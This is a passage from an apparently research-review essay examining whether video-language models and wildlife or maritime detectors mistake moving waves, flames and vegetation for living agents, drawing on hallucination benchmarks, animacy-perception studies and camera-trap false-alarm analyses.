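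The models did much worse on missing outcomes. Most scored far below 50%, so they usually reported an ending that the clip didn't show. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Qwen2-VL scored near 50% because they usually gave the same answer to both forms of the question, which is right for one form and wrong for the other. They answered both forms correctly only about 7% of the time. Tarsier2 did best on this stricter measure, at 29.1%.

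The wording of the question matters here too. Tarsier2 seldom invented the ending when it described a clip in its own words, but usually reported it when a question mentioned that ending. A model can also avoid inventing an ending by describing very little, so a low figure in the last column does not prove that the model watched carefully.

Chen and colleagues then cut videos of dives short at different points and asked Qwen3-VL whether the diver entered the water. Its accuracy was 80.4% when the clip stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, 27.6% at three tenths and 5.9% at halfway. Its answers depended on how far the dive had gone, but this does not show that the model used motion, because one frame of a person in mid-air is enough to suggest a splash.

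Comparing similar clips comes closer to separating appearance from movement. The researchers paired clips from the same source video that showed nearly identical people and backgrounds, but only one clip in each pair contained the action. As the clips became more alike, Qwen3-VL's accuracy about the missing action fell from 61.5% to 12.5%. The model seems to have responded more to how the clips looked than to the movement in them.

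The scene does not explain all of these false reports. As expected, Qwen3-VL made more errors about actions that were common in a scene. Its accuracy was 66.2% for the least common actions and 48.6% for the most common. But among common actions, it was less accurate on those weakly tied to the scene (41.7%) than on those strongly tied to it (66.6%). The weakly tied actions tend to be things people do everywhere, such as entering or picking something up. If this holds for beaches, a model may be more likely to falsely report someone walking than someone surfing.

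MoHallBench covers only human actions, and its questions are about what people do rather than whether anyone is there, so it gives only indirect evidence about an empty beach. It shows that models fill in events based on what usually happens, and they could also fill in a person who usually appears.

### Can motion mislead a model that hardly uses it?

A model that ignores motion can still make mistakes because of how moving things look and where they appear. If it had learned to associate surf with surfers and campfires with campers, it might report people more often in videos of waves and campfires than in videos of chairs. Movement would seem to be the reason, but the model would be responding to foam, sand or firelight.

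Some of the stronger models use motion. Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 600 pairs of videos with the same people, objects and background but different movement or timing. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair came with two questions whose answers differed between the videos, and a model had to get all four answers right. Guessing would succeed on 6.3% of pairs.

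GPT-5 solved 46.3% of the pairs and Gemini 3 Pro 48.2%, compared with 98.2% for people. GPT-5's score fell to 3.0% when the researchers shuffled the frames and to 4.5% when they gave it only one frame. Its right answers therefore depended on having several frames in the right order. If such a model mislabels a film of waves, motion may have contributed to the error.

The ability has large gaps, however. Both models failed on the shaken cup, which tests the contrast between moving and still that the movement rule depends on. At one frame per second, a model could easily miss the shaking. Both models also did worse on pairs about how an action happens, such as its speed or force, than on pairs about which action it is. GPT-5 solved 32.4% of the first kind and 58.3% of the second. Newer models have since replaced both.

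Training aimed at motion can make a model rely on motion much more. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model solved 58.1% of paired questions with the full video, 13.2% with shuffled frames and 7.4% with a single frame. Guessing would give 13.3%.

Kim and colleagues achieved a similar effect by altering ordinary clips. They reversed, mirrored, sped up or slowed them down, among other changes, and asked questions whose answers followed from the change. Because the same scene could lead to different answers, recognising the scene did not help. These examples made up only about 6% of the training data. The resulting models averaged 94.5% to 96.3% accuracy on six new sets of questions about motion. When the researchers replaced every frame with the middle one for two of the models, accuracy fell to about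 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The encoder limits how much such training can help. On speed differences absent from the training data, the small version of the model scored 98.7%. The same training with SigLIP, an encoder that processes frames separately, yielded only 55.7%.

Other tests from 2026 show that many models make little use of frame order without such training. Models in *What's the Catch?* (2026) consistently detected when noise replaced a frame, but were generally close to chance at detecting when two neighbouring frames were swapped. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), more than half of the models scored below chance on a task that required distinguishing similar frames in a sequence, although people scored clearly above chance.

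Sethuraman and colleagues found the same gap when they altered either the appearance or the timing of videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of appearance changes, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of timing changes, such as a missing or shuffled stretch. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 56.2% of appearance changes, up from 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but both detected only about 3% of timing changes. In one example, a reversed video showed a burning candle growing back, but the model described the candle as melting normally.

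Motion is therefore an unlikely cause of the wave error in many of the smaller open models, and a possible one in GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and models with special motion training. But greater use of motion could also reduce the error, since waves and animals move differently. The effect depends largely on what the training data links movement to. Many of the altered clips Kim and colleagues used came from collections of human activity, such as Kinetics-700 and Charades-Ego. The added questions were mostly about speed, direction and order, and none were about whether anything was alive. Ordinary captions for the same kind of footage would still link movement with people.

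## Can models tell an agent from an object by how it moves?

A model that uses motion could still avoid the wave error if it could distinguish the way waves move from the way animals move. People can often tell from movement alone whether something is an agent, even when it is only a shape on a screen. Researchers have recently tested models using several of the psychological tests of this ability.

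### What makes a moving shape look alive

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle. Viewers described the shapes as aggressive, shy or brave, and told very similar stories of chase and escape. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so this impression came mainly from their movement. But *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) points out that Heider and Simmel created the movements by hand and did not control them carefully. The film therefore can't show which features of the movement mattered.

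*Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) reviews later experiments that varied these features separately. Many of the cues suggest that a thing has its own source of energy. A shape looks more alive if it starts moving with nothing touching it, or suddenly changes speed or direction without a collision. Dots moving up look alive more often than dots moving down at the same speed. When a disc goes up and down like a ball but clearly violates conservation of energy, people tend to see it as jumping instead of bouncing. A shape also looks more alive when its long axis points along its path, perhaps because most animals travel head first.

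Other cues involve two objects. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people one square running into another. If the second square moved off at once, the first seemed to have pushed it. If the second moved off about twice as fast as the first, it sometimes seemed to move by itself. In later films, the second square left quickly before the first arrived, and viewers said it was running away. Shapes also look alive when one chases another, but only if the pursuer heads fairly directly toward its target. When the pursuer's heading could stray more than 30 degrees from the target, people could no longer detect the chase, even though the pursuer was still following.

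People may not have to learn all of these cues. According to Lemaire and Vallortigara, newly hatched chicks with no experience of moving things prefer objects that start moving on their own and change speed. A model has to learn any such cues from its training data.

Neither review describes experiments on real waves or flames, so the entries for them below are judgements based on how they usually behave.

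| Cue | Bird | Breaking wave | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from rest with no visible push | yes | seldom, since it usually arrives already moving | yes, when it flares up |
| Changes speed or direction with no visible push | yes | partly: it slows and breaks, but keeps roughly the same heading | yes, constantly |
| Moves upwards | yes | briefly, as the crest rises | yes |
| Long axis points along its path | yes | no, the crest travels side-on | mostly |
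| Chases or avoids something | often | no | no |

A flame has most of the cues that a single object can have, while a wave has few. If models used these cues as people do, they should mistake fire for an agent more often than they mistake surf for one. A flame even has its own energy supply, the fuel it burns. A wave gets its energy from the wind, but a viewer can't see the wind pushing it. Lemaire and Vallortigara describe the same difficulty with a branch, which might be moving because of the wind or a bird.

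Waves and flames lack the cues that depend on a goal, such as going around an obstacle to reach something. This may help explain why no picture of water or fire had a positive average rating for agency in Jozwik and colleagues' study.

### Recognising real things from moving dots

Most of the films used to study these cues showed invented movements. In *Disentangling object category representations driven by dynamic and static visual input*, Robert, Ungerleider and Vaziri-Pashkam (2022) instead took movement from videos of real things in six categories: humans, mammals, reptiles, tools, balls, and pendulums or swings. They applied the movement from each video to random dots, so that the object was visible only when the dots moved, much as in SpookyBench.

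Kish reports in *Movement Information Offers Critical Visual Cues* that 430 participants recognised the objects correctly 76% of the time. The researchers then scanned the brains of 15 people while they watched some of the most recognisable videos and looked at still pictures of the same objects. For both the dot videos and the stills, a classifier could identify an object's category from activity in every higher visual region they examined. Classifiers trained on one format also did better than chance on the other, so the brain seems to represent an object's category in partly the same way whether the information comes from movement or from appearance.

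However, the 76% doesn't measure how well people recognise a way of moving, because moving dots also reveal an outline. One of the videos showed a giraffe, which people could probably name from its outline even if it slid along without walking. The three non-living categories were all manufactured things, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise fire or water from movement.

Darjani, Vaziri-Pashkam and Bakhtiari (2025), in *The role of motion cues in object representation*, gave the same dot videos to SlowFast, a network trained to recognise human actions, which has one pathway for slow changes and another for fast ones. Responses in two brain regions that respond to bodies and their movements resembled those of the slow pathway more than those of the fast one, even when the researchers cut the connections between the pathways. A slow pathway trained on its own resembled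 those regions less, so training alongside the fast pathway had affected what the slow one learned. These comparisons do not show whether SlowFast can tell the animals from the objects.

Networks can recognise human actions from movement alone. Peng, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Human Visual Pathways for Action Recognition versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three networks on the same 15 kinds of human action. The network given only optical flow was right 70% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. The network given only still frames was right 85% of the time, and the one given both was right 87% of the time. Adding movement to appearance improved accuracy by only two percentage points, so training on videos like these does little to make a network rely on movement.

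### Dots at the joints

In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) used point-light displays to build a test called ActPLD. Its 228 clips were made from recordings of real movement; 158 show one person and 70 show two people interacting. Six models had to choose the action from three options, such as walking or dancing, and answer a similar question about the person's intention.

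| Correct answers (guessing: 33%) | One person: action | One person: intention | Two people: action | Two people: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.1% | 36.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 44.3% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 36.7% | 41.4% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.7% | 45.6% | 27.1% | 34.3% |

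The researchers tested only two people, who were right about 93% of the time. Kadambi and colleagues describe the models as slightly above chance, but only three of the 24 scores are clearly above the range expected from guessing. A model that guessed would usually score between about 26% and 41% on 158 clips, and between about 22% and 44% on 70 clips.

The models probably misjudged intentions because they had not recognized the actions. They were about as bad at naming an action as at naming its purpose, and they tended to get both wrong for the same actions. The input may partly explain this. Each model received eight consecutive frames, each only 128 pixels wide and high. At 30 frames per second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, less than one step of a normal walk. The people presumably watched the whole clip.

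*Beyond Screenshots* showed that at least two of these models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, can recognise simple movements. Detecting that a button slides across a screen is much easier than working out that a dozen dots belong to one body, and the models may have failed at the second step.

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a few anecdotes of models failing to recognise point-light figures as human. In one, a model labelled a slightly rotated picture of a figure a constellation. Gemini 2.0 failed even when the figures' limbs were spread exaggeratedly wide. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but a small rotation could still make it fail. Mistaking a person for a constellation is the opposite of the wave error, because the model attributes too little life to the dots.

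ActPLD can't show whether models also make the reverse mistake of reporting a person who isn't there, because every clip shows people and every answer option names something people do.

### Triangles that mock, chase or drift

The Frith-Happé animations, a set of short films inspired by Heider and Simmel's, include movement without a purpose. Each film shows two triangles in one of three conditions. In some films, one triangle tricks or mocks the other. In others, one chases or follows the other. In the rest, the triangles drift about independently.

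In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to describe 12 of these films. Three other language models then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

| What the triangles do | Average intention score |
|---|---|
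| Trick, mock or persuade | 2.31 |
| Chase or follow | 1.97 |
| Drift independently | 0.92 |

The score for the drifting triangles is the closest these studies come to a false-alarm rate for motion. Nothing visibly pushes the triangles, so a model that treated any self-propelled shape as an agent should have described them as agents. The models attributed little intention to them, which is evidence against a strong form of the movement rule.

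A model could also get a low score by describing everything blandly. The models did attribute much less intention to the tricking and mocking triangles than typical adults do (2.31 compared with 4.3), but they attributed even less to the drifting triangles, so bland descriptions can't be the whole explanation. The models that scored the descriptions knew which kind of film each one was about, which could have lowered the scores for drifting triangles. The evidence is also limited to four films of each kind.

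Zhang and colleagues showed the models each film, which lasts about 20 seconds, as a numbered grid of 16 stills rather than as video. At roughly one still every 1.25 seconds, the grid could miss a quick dodge or a hesitation. For five of the nine models, the scores for the three kinds of film fell in the expected order, and these were the models that benefited from having the stills numbered. The models therefore seem to miss some of the intention because they have difficulty following the sequence. Better input might raise the scores for all three kinds of film, including the drifting triangles.

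People don't always agree on what moving triangles are doing, which makes it hard to mark a model's description as wrong. Yun and Lu (2025), in *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, asked 114 people to choose one of 27 labels, such as "flirt", "escape" and "ignore", for each of 27 animations. Most animations received several different labels. GPT-4o concentrated its answers on fewer labels, most often "follow", "avoid" and "hug". But the list had no label for shapes that merely drift, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o would wrongly attribute a purpose to them.

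### Will it go to the same object or repeat its path?

Someone who sees a girl walk to a cake will probably expect her to go to the cake again, even if it has moved. But a ball that rolled left after a push should roll left again after the same push, whatever is now on the left. The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this difference in 1998 to show that infants attribute goals to agents but not to objects.

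*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* describes a version of the test given to adults and eight models. In 100 videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects. In another 100, a pendulum pushes an inanimate actor such as a ball towards one of them. The two objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next, one with the actor going to the same object in its new place and one with the actor going to the same place as before.

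Of the people who saw an animate actor, 75 out of 100 chose the same object, which the researchers count as correct. Of those who saw an inanimate actor, 81 out of 100 correctly chose the same path. Five of the eight models did significantly worse than people on the animate videos, according to the study's table, though its discussion gives the number as six.

These accuracy figures can hide a model that gives the same kind of answer to everything. It is more informative to compare how often each model expected the actor to go to the same object in the two conditions:

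difference = share of "same object" answers for animate actors − share for inanimate actors

| | "Same object", animate | "Same object", inanimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 points |
| People | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
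| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

The bottom four models made no useful distinction between a dog and a ball. They didn't fail because they couldn't recognise the actors, since the eight models were right 98% of the time on average when asked directly whether each actor was animate. They may have failed to follow the sequence of frames, or they may have followed it but not expected the dog to have a goal, and their scores are consistent with either explanation.

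Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. It answered correctly on 94% of the inanimate videos, so it could follow a path and interpret the answer pictures. But 63% of the time, it predicted that animate actors would repeat their path. It apparently tracked the movement without inferring a goal from it.

GPT-5.2 made the mistake closer to the wave error. It expected inanimate actors to go to the same object 42% of the time, significantly more often than people did. It may have attributed goals to balls, or it may just have tended to choose the picture with the familiar pairing of actor and object, but the study does not test which.

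Even so, the task provides little evidence of how models recognise an agent from its movement. The actors were icons whose appearance made clear what they were, and the inanimate ones moved only after a visible push from a pendulum, a cue that is missing from footage of a wave, for example.

The same study also trained small networks, and one experiment shows how easy the movement rule is to learn when it is always right. In the artificial training sequences, an actor that changed position between the first two frames counted as self-propelled and therefore animate, and one that stayed put counted as inanimate. With 320 training examples, the network learned to classify the actors perfectly within 20 passes through the data.

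### Explaining a movement by simulating it

The best match to human judgements of moving shapes came from a program that tests possible explanations for the motion. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) created PHASE, a set of 500 animations. Each shows two trapezoids moving among walls, coloured landmarks and circular objects that they can push or carry. Each trapezoid has one of 36 goals, such as taking the blue circle to the red landmark or getting away from the other trapezoid. Their relationship can be friendly, neutral or adversarial.

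The researchers' model, SIMPLE, works out the goals in four steps:

1. It proposes 15 explanations, each giving the trapezoids' goals, their relationship and how strong they are.
2. For each explanation, it simulates how the trapezoids would move, using a planner to choose their actions and a physics engine to calculate the results.
3. It compares the simulated paths with the real ones.
4. It looks for a stretch where the two differ, revises the explanation to fit that stretch better, and repeats the process, for six rounds in all.

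An explanation becomes more probable as its simulated paths get closer to the real ones:

probability of an explanation ∝ its probability beforehand × e^(−0.05 × total gap between simulated and real paths)

If two explanations are equally probable beforehand and their total gaps are 20 and 60, their exponential terms are e^(−1), or 0.37, and e^(−3), or 0.05, so the first explanation is about seven times as probable as the second.

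On 100 test animations, people identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. Every alternative, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation below 0.6.

Ying and colleagues conclude that understanding such scenes takes physical reasoning as well as visual pattern recognition. Results from a version of SIMPLE without physics partly support this. When the trapezoids had unrelated goals, this version usually recognised that their relationship was neutral but identified only 35% of the goals. The comparison with Gemini is less even, because SIMPLE received the exact positions of everything in the scene and appears to use the same simulator that generated the animations. Gemini had to extract the movement from video first, so its errors could come from missing the motion or from misinterpreting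 it.

SocialGNN, a network trained on PHASE, is easier to diagnose because it received the positions and speeds directly, so its errors came from misinterpreting the purpose of the motion. When two trapezoids competed for the same circle, it classified none of their relationships correctly. In a tug-of-war, both trapezoids stay attached to the circle and move together, which resembles cooperation. SIMPLE also had trouble with these scenes, identifying 59% of the goals, compared with 76% for people.

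PHASE does not test whether a model mistakes an object for an agent. The instructions to Gemini called the trapezoids "creatures" and listed their possible goals, and SIMPLE also assumes that both have goals. In principle, researchers could add an explanation in which nothing has a goal and physics alone produces the movement. That explanation should fit a breaking wave better than one involving goals. But simulating water or fire is much harder than simulating flat shapes, and SIMPLE already takes a lot of computation.

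### The missing waves

None of these tests includes waves, fire, smoke or any other natural non-living movement. The closest substitutes are the balls and pendulums in Robert and colleagues' dot videos, the pushed objects in the Woodward task and the drifting triangles. The triangles are the most useful for predicting how models would respond to waves, because they move without a visible push or a goal.

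The drifting triangles are a better substitute for waves than for fire, because they probably have fewer of the cues to life than a flame, which rises, flares up and keeps changing direction. A model that attributes little intention to the triangles could still attribute more to a flame. The triangles also lack surroundings, such as a beach or a campsite, that could suggest a living thing.

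## What happens when moving plants and water set off animal and person detectors?

Outdoor cameras constantly record moving grass, branches and water, which psychologists' animations leave out. Ecologists use automatic cameras to count animals, and engineers are developing drones that search for people in the sea. Some of the software for these jobs is designed to rely on movement, so its errors show what happens when a system treats moving things as animals. Grass is alive, unlike a wave, so labelling it "animal" mistakes one kind of living thing for another.

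### Subtracting the background

Background subtraction finds moving things by removing everything that stays the same. With a fixed camera, it takes three steps:

1. **Model the empty scene.** The program estimates how each pixel looks when nothing is passing, for example by taking its median (middle) value over many frames.
2. **Subtract.** It compares each pixel in a new frame with that background value.
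3. **Keep what changed.** It marks a pixel as foreground if the difference exceeds a threshold, and joins neighbouring foreground pixels into one object.

This works well for a deer crossing a bare field, because each pixel shows the field most of the time, but it works badly for moving leaves. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a leaf has a brightness of 60 when the leaf covers it and 200 when the sky shows. If the leaf covers it in five of nine frames, the median is 60, and a program with a threshold of 50 marks the pixel as changed in the other four frames, though nothing has entered the scene. A threshold above 140 would prevent this, but the program would then miss any deer whose brightness differs from the field's by less than the threshold.

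Rippling water causes the same problem because glints appear and disappear. In *Vessel Detection and Tracking Method Based on Video Surveillance*, sun reflections made background subtraction less accurate, and the method needed a separate filter for water, based mostly on counting edges.

*PARDINUS* (De la Rosa, Rivera and colleagues, 2023) describes two wildlife tools that work in a similar way. Zilong counts the pixels that differ between consecutive photographs and classifies the photographs as containing an animal if the count is high enough, which is almost exactly the movement rule. Sherlock compares each photograph with a median background. *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sherlock raised false alarms on 7.9% of the empty pictures in a set showing either badgers or nothing, and that its false-alarm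 rate becomes extremely high when there are many species.

*Animal Scanner* (Yousif, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) combines background subtraction with a classifier. It divides each frame into 736 blocks and compares each block with the same block in other frames. It joins the changed blocks into regions, discards some that reflect only a change in lighting, and passes the rest to a small neural network, which labels each one human, animal or background. The network was trained on 30,000 cropped regions, a third of them background, and labeled 93.4% of test regions correctly.

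The full program did much worse on windy scenes. It wrongly found an animal or person in 46% of the empty sequences from a site with moving grass and 69% of those from a site with swaying treetops. In one published example, it labelled moving grass as both an animal and a human. It missed no animals at these two sites, but the published percentages imply that only about nine of the 328 sequences contained any.

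Movement contributed to these errors by determining which regions the network had to label. The network itself received still crops, so it chose the labels by appearance. Every swaying branch gave it another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake was enough for the program to keep the whole sequence. Suppose the network mislabels 6.6% of background regions, in line with its overall error rate, and a windy sequence produces ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

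1 − 0.934^10 ≈ 49%

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the number of chances for error can't fully explain the false alarms. The treetop sequences had more false alarms than the grass sequences, even though they averaged only 7 images compared with 35.

The program also missed an animal that stayed still throughout a sequence, because background subtraction never passed that part of the picture to the network.

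### What sets off a camera trap

A camera trap is an unattended camera that takes pictures when its sensor detects a passing animal. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical kind, whose sensor responds to moving heat. When triggered, the camera takes five photographs about a second apart, and it repeats the sequence if the animal is still there.

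*Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (Subedi, 2024) lists wind, warm air rising from the ground, swaying vegetation, falling branches and changes in light as other triggers for the sensor. A campfire would presumably trigger it too, since it is hot and moving. Sometimes the sensor correctly detects an animal, but the animal leaves before the camera has finished taking pictures.

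Moving plants and water can cause cameras to take an enormous number of empty pictures. Yousif and colleagues cite a study of cameras in a forest canopy, where moving vegetation caused 98% of the triggers. Boscoe, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *GreenCrossingAI*, report that 96% of about a million images from beside a motorway in Oregon contained no animal. In the four collections that Zhang and colleagues used, between 46% and 79% of the images were empty. Researchers can't always clear the vegetation. *A Machine Learning Application to Camera‐Traps* notes that studies of pollination and fruit-eating need the surroundings left as they are.

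### False triggers and false labels

Many ecologists remove the empty pictures with MegaDetector, a model that a Microsoft team introduced in 2019. It draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles, and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users choose a threshold and ignore boxes that score below it.

When grass sets off the sensor, that is a false trigger. MegaDetector corrects the mistake if it finds nothing in the picture, and produces a false label only if it draws a box around the grass or something else that isn't an animal, person or vehicle.

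Boscoe and colleagues say that MegaDetector can mistake sticks or boulders for tortoise shells. A boulder doesn't move, so the error must come from its appearance. They also report false detections of swaying branches, but MegaDetector processes one still picture at a time, so it has no direct information about the swaying. At most, it could respond to implied motion, such as blur or a bent stem.

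False labels on camera-trap pictures are easy to misread because movement can trigger the camera. If wind triggers nearly every picture, nearly every false label will be on a picture of wind-blown plants, even if movement has no effect on the model. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare those pictures with timer-triggered pictures of the same plants on a calm day.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that many of MegaDetector's weakest false detections are of stationary objects. The researchers added a check for boxes with confidence scores between 0.01 and 0.20. If the next frame had a similarly weak box in almost exactly the same place, the program treated both pictures as empty. Their results with and without this check imply that it removed at least 39% of the empty pictures in three collections and at least 17% in the fourth. A swaying branch would usually shift the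 box enough to escape the check. Most users set a higher confidence threshold, so they would never see these detections.

The check uses movement as a sign of life, since it rules out anything that stays put as an animal. The full method also compared each remaining picture with the same camera's closest empty picture in time. Adding the check to this comparison reduced false alarms from 64–89% of empty pictures to 5–8%, but raised the share of missed pictures (mostly of animals) from 0.2–2.0% to 1.8–5.9%. Zhang and colleagues warn that swaying plants could make the method less accurate.

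Camera-trap photographs can also bring labelling errors into training data. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) explains that people often give one species label to a whole burst of photographs, though the animal may appear in only one or two. A classifier trained on whole frames would learn from some pictures labelled "deer" that show only vegetation.

### How often does MegaDetector find animals in empty pictures?

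De la Rosa and colleagues tested MegaDetector on 7,500 empty pictures from Spanish nature parks. It falsely detected something in 3.4% of them, compared with 40% to 64% for three other ready-made models. It also missed 20.7% of the 1,645 pictures that did contain animals. The researchers had shrunk the pictures from 2,560 × 1,920 pixels to 384 × 256, which probably made small animals harder to detect.

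The threshold also affects the rate. Zhang and colleagues cite a test on pictures from Arctic Alaska:

| Confidence threshold | Empty pictures with a false detection | Animal pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 75% |

Other studies report low error rates but calculate them differently. In *Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats*, MegaDetector falsely detected animals or people in 2.3% of all photographs, including those that did contain animals or people. It also missed fast-moving bats, which we would not expect from a model that treated movement as a sign of life. In *Optimizing the automated recognition of individual animals to support population monitoring*, 129 of 2,652 detections (4.9%) were false, with rocks and vegetation given as examples. That percentage is a share of detections, not of empty pictures,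 so it can't be compared directly with the 3.4% from Spain.

None of these studies counts false alarms on moving vegetation separately from those on rocks, stumps and other still objects. We therefore know roughly how often MegaDetector raises false alarms at some sites, but not how many involve something moving.

Some apparent false alarms come from gaps in the human annotations. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports 904 false positives from a system that uses MegaDetector to find animals and a second model to name them. In 854 cases, the detection matched no box drawn by the human annotators, but many of these detections were of real animals, or parts of them, that the annotators had not marked. Apparent false alarms on waves or grass may also include unmarked animals, so it is worth rechecking the images before counting them as model errors.

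### Why a low error rate can still produce mostly false detections

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false detections when most frames are empty. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the animals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty frames. The table shows what happens with 10,000 frames, counting one detection per frame.

| Empty frames (invented example) | Animals correctly found | False detections | False share of all detections |
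|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 98% | 190 | 490 | 72% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. Only the share of empty frames changes. In general:

false share = (false-alarm rate × share empty) ÷ (false-alarm rate × share empty + hit rate × share with animals)

De la Rosa and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of the pictures in which MegaDetector found something would be empty. If 98% of all pictures were empty, as in the forest canopy, that share would rise to about 68% at the same error rates. Keeping the share to 10% there would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, even for a detector that found 95% of the animals.

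Even if half of a model's detections are of grass, the model may not be mistaking movement for life. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate and no such tendency would produce the same result at a windy enough site. The false-alarm rate on empty frames is more informative, especially if researchers calculate it separately for moving and still scenes.

### When "no detection" does not mean "empty"

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector's output is then the same for a picture with a missed animal as for an empty one. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) measured the harm of treating both as empty. They used MegaDetector to find animals in pictures from the American Southwest and a classifier to identify the species in each cropped image. When MegaDetector found nothing, they either labelled the picture "empty" or gave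 the whole picture to a second classifier.

They tried this with three types of classifier. Labelling the pictures "empty" gave an overall accuracy of 49% to 50%, while using the second classifier gave 67% to 68%. The largest difference was 18.5 percentage points. Most of this loss must come from animals that MegaDetector missed, so the result is little evidence about its false alarms.

The second classifier needed examples of empty scenes, which the training set lacked. The researchers made some by averaging pictures from the same place, date and time, much as background subtraction models an empty scene. Cropping also reduced static bias of the kind found in video models. On pictures containing animals, it raised one classifier's accuracy at unfamiliar sites from 53% to 75%, probably because the classifier could no longer rely so much on the scenery.

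### People and boats at sea

Detectors that search for people in open water provide a closer test of false detections caused by waves. For *SeaDronesSee*, Varga, Kiefer and colleagues (2021) filmed volunteers swimming there and tested three tracking programs on the footage.

| Program | People found | False detections | False share of all detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT-R34 | 30.1% | 2,502 | 31.6% |
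| FairMOT-D34 | 57.2% | 3,604 | 22.2% |
| Tracktor++ | 85.5% | 7,271 | 25.8% |

Between a fifth and a third of the detections were false, but Varga and colleagues do not report what caused them. They name reflections and shadows as possible causes of both false and missed detections, and mention waves and foam only as things that can hide people. Some of the false detections could also be driftwood or badly placed boxes around real swimmers.

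For *MOBDrone*, Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues (2022) collected 126,170 drone images of the sea off an Italian beach, with divers acting as people who had fallen overboard. They tested nine detectors trained on everyday photographs and reported that background objects such as rocks often caused false detections. Nearly 35,000 of the images show only clear water and could be used to measure how often a detector reports a person in an empty sea, but the study does not give that figure.

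It does report the detectors' errors on real people. The best detector correctly labelled 28.5% of them "person", but labelled 26.6% "bird" and 19.0% "airplane", and missed 18.2% entirely. A detector that labels a swimmer "airplane" mistakes a living thing for an object, even though the swimmer is in moving water.

No study covered here sorts false detections of people at sea by cause, so we can't tell how many were due to waves or foam. Two studies of other objects do test particular features of the water.

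For *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024), researchers collected pictures resembling the view from an unmanned boat and painted the reflections out of copies to test the effect of reflections alone. They also designed a filter for detections caused by reflections, which removed about 35% of the false detections and only 1.65% of the correct ones. This suggests that reflections caused a substantial share of the errors. But a boat's reflection looks like a boat, so the detectors were probably responding to resemblance rather than movement.

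Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hull First, Wake Second*, studied something closer to movement. A ship's wake is a visible trace of its motion, so even a still photograph of one implies that the ship is moving. Wakes are often larger and clearer than the ships themselves, and a detector can learn to treat them as evidence of a ship. Wang and colleagues marked ships, wakes and wake-like patches of water in about 10,000 images. They then weakened the signal from the wake and measured how far the detector's confidence fell:

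wake reliance = average confidence before weakening − average confidence after

They compared eight existing detectors with HullWake, which they designed to rely mainly on the hull. The table shows four of the eight. Average precision, also used to score the face detectors, ranges from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Average precision, all ships | Ships with little or no wake | False detections on wake-like water | Wake reliance |
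|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 51.9 | 40.6 | 131 | 0.239 |
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6 | 43.2 | 118 | 0.226 |
| YOLO11-m | 57.3 | 45.5 | 109 | 0.207 |
| Mask2Former | 58.9 | 48.6 | 90 | 0.178 |
| HullWake | 61.8 | 54.6 | 62 | 0.128 |

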